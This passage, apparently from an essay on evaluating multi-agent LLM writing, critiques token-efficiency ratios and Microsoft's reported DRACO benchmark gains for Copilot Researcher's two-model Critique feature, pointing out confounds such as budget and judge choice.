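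Some studies of fiction report efficiency instead of matching budgets. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each method's score by the number of tokens it used. Groups came first on story generation, and single agents came first on two sets of question-answering tasks. This ratio is difficult to interpret because a group that uses four times as many tokens must score more than four times as high to win, and whether it does depends heavily on where the scale starts. The ratio also favors mediocre text that uses few tokens, since a story that scores half as well with a quarter of the tokens counts as twice as efficient. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) likewise divides the reduction in a repetition measure by the tokens used in all calls for one story. Counting every call is useful because its multi-agent method averaged 4.65 calls per story, but less repetition doesn't necessarily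 make a better story.

Very few tests give both sides the same budget and compare the finished prose, although such tests would not be hard to run. For the water notice, researchers could give the same model and facts to a debate and to each of the four single-writer methods, allow each 14,300 tokens, and require exactly one notice of at most 200 words. Residents could compare the notices without knowing which method produced them, and an engineer could count the factual errors. Repeating this for a few hundred notices would show whether exchanging drafts produces better notices than a single writer does with the same number of tokens.

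### Microsoft's Critique feature

The best-known commercial result comes from a different design, Critique, which is part of Researcher, the Copilot tool that also offers Model Council. One model plans the research, finds sources and writes a draft. A second model then checks the reliability of the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for its key claims, and produces an improved version. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* identifies the first model as OpenAI's GPT and the reviewer as a layer based on Anthropic's Claude. The feedback goes only one way, so this isn't debate as Motger and colleagues use the term.

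Microsoft tested Researcher with Critique on *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks taken from user requests to Perplexity's Deep Research tool. An LLM judge grades each report on factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations, using criteria written for that task. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Microsoft reported that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. This implies scores of about 57 and 50. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

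That comparison does not isolate the effect of critique. Researcher and Perplexity's tool may also differ in their search methods, prompts, drafting models and computing budgets, so Researcher might have scored higher than Perplexity's tool even without a reviewer.

A second comparison, with the single-model version of Researcher, is more informative:

| Criterion | Gain with Critique |
| --- | --- |
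| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation quality | +3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, and citation quality also improved. Of the ten subject areas, only academic questions and searches for obscure facts showed no significant improvement. This is good evidence that the second stage as a whole helped. The largest gain was in breadth and depth, which is consistent with the reviewer's instructions to look for missing angles and fill gaps. Longer reports could also explain this gain, but Microsoft did not publish the word counts needed to check.

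The second stage adds another model from a different company, more computation, detailed criteria and a complete rewrite, all at once. The reviewer generates the final version, although gauravanand writes that the design strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". Claude may have written better prose than GPT even without criticising the draft first. Microsoft gives no token counts, costs or running times, so readers cannot tell what a single model could have done with the same budget.

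The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, which it describes as the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper. A Steel.dev leaderboard lists the same Perplexity system at 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, about 20 points above the score that Microsoft's figures imply. Changing the judge therefore changed the score by almost three times Microsoft's lead. Both systems' scores might rise or fall together, leaving their order the same, but Microsoft reported its own system's results with only one judge.

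Testing the critique itself would require a few more versions of Researcher, all with the same sources and token budget. GPT could revise its own draft using the reviewer's criteria, Claude could rewrite GPT's draft without those criteria, or Claude could write the whole report alone. In another version, Claude could write only a critique and GPT could make the changes.
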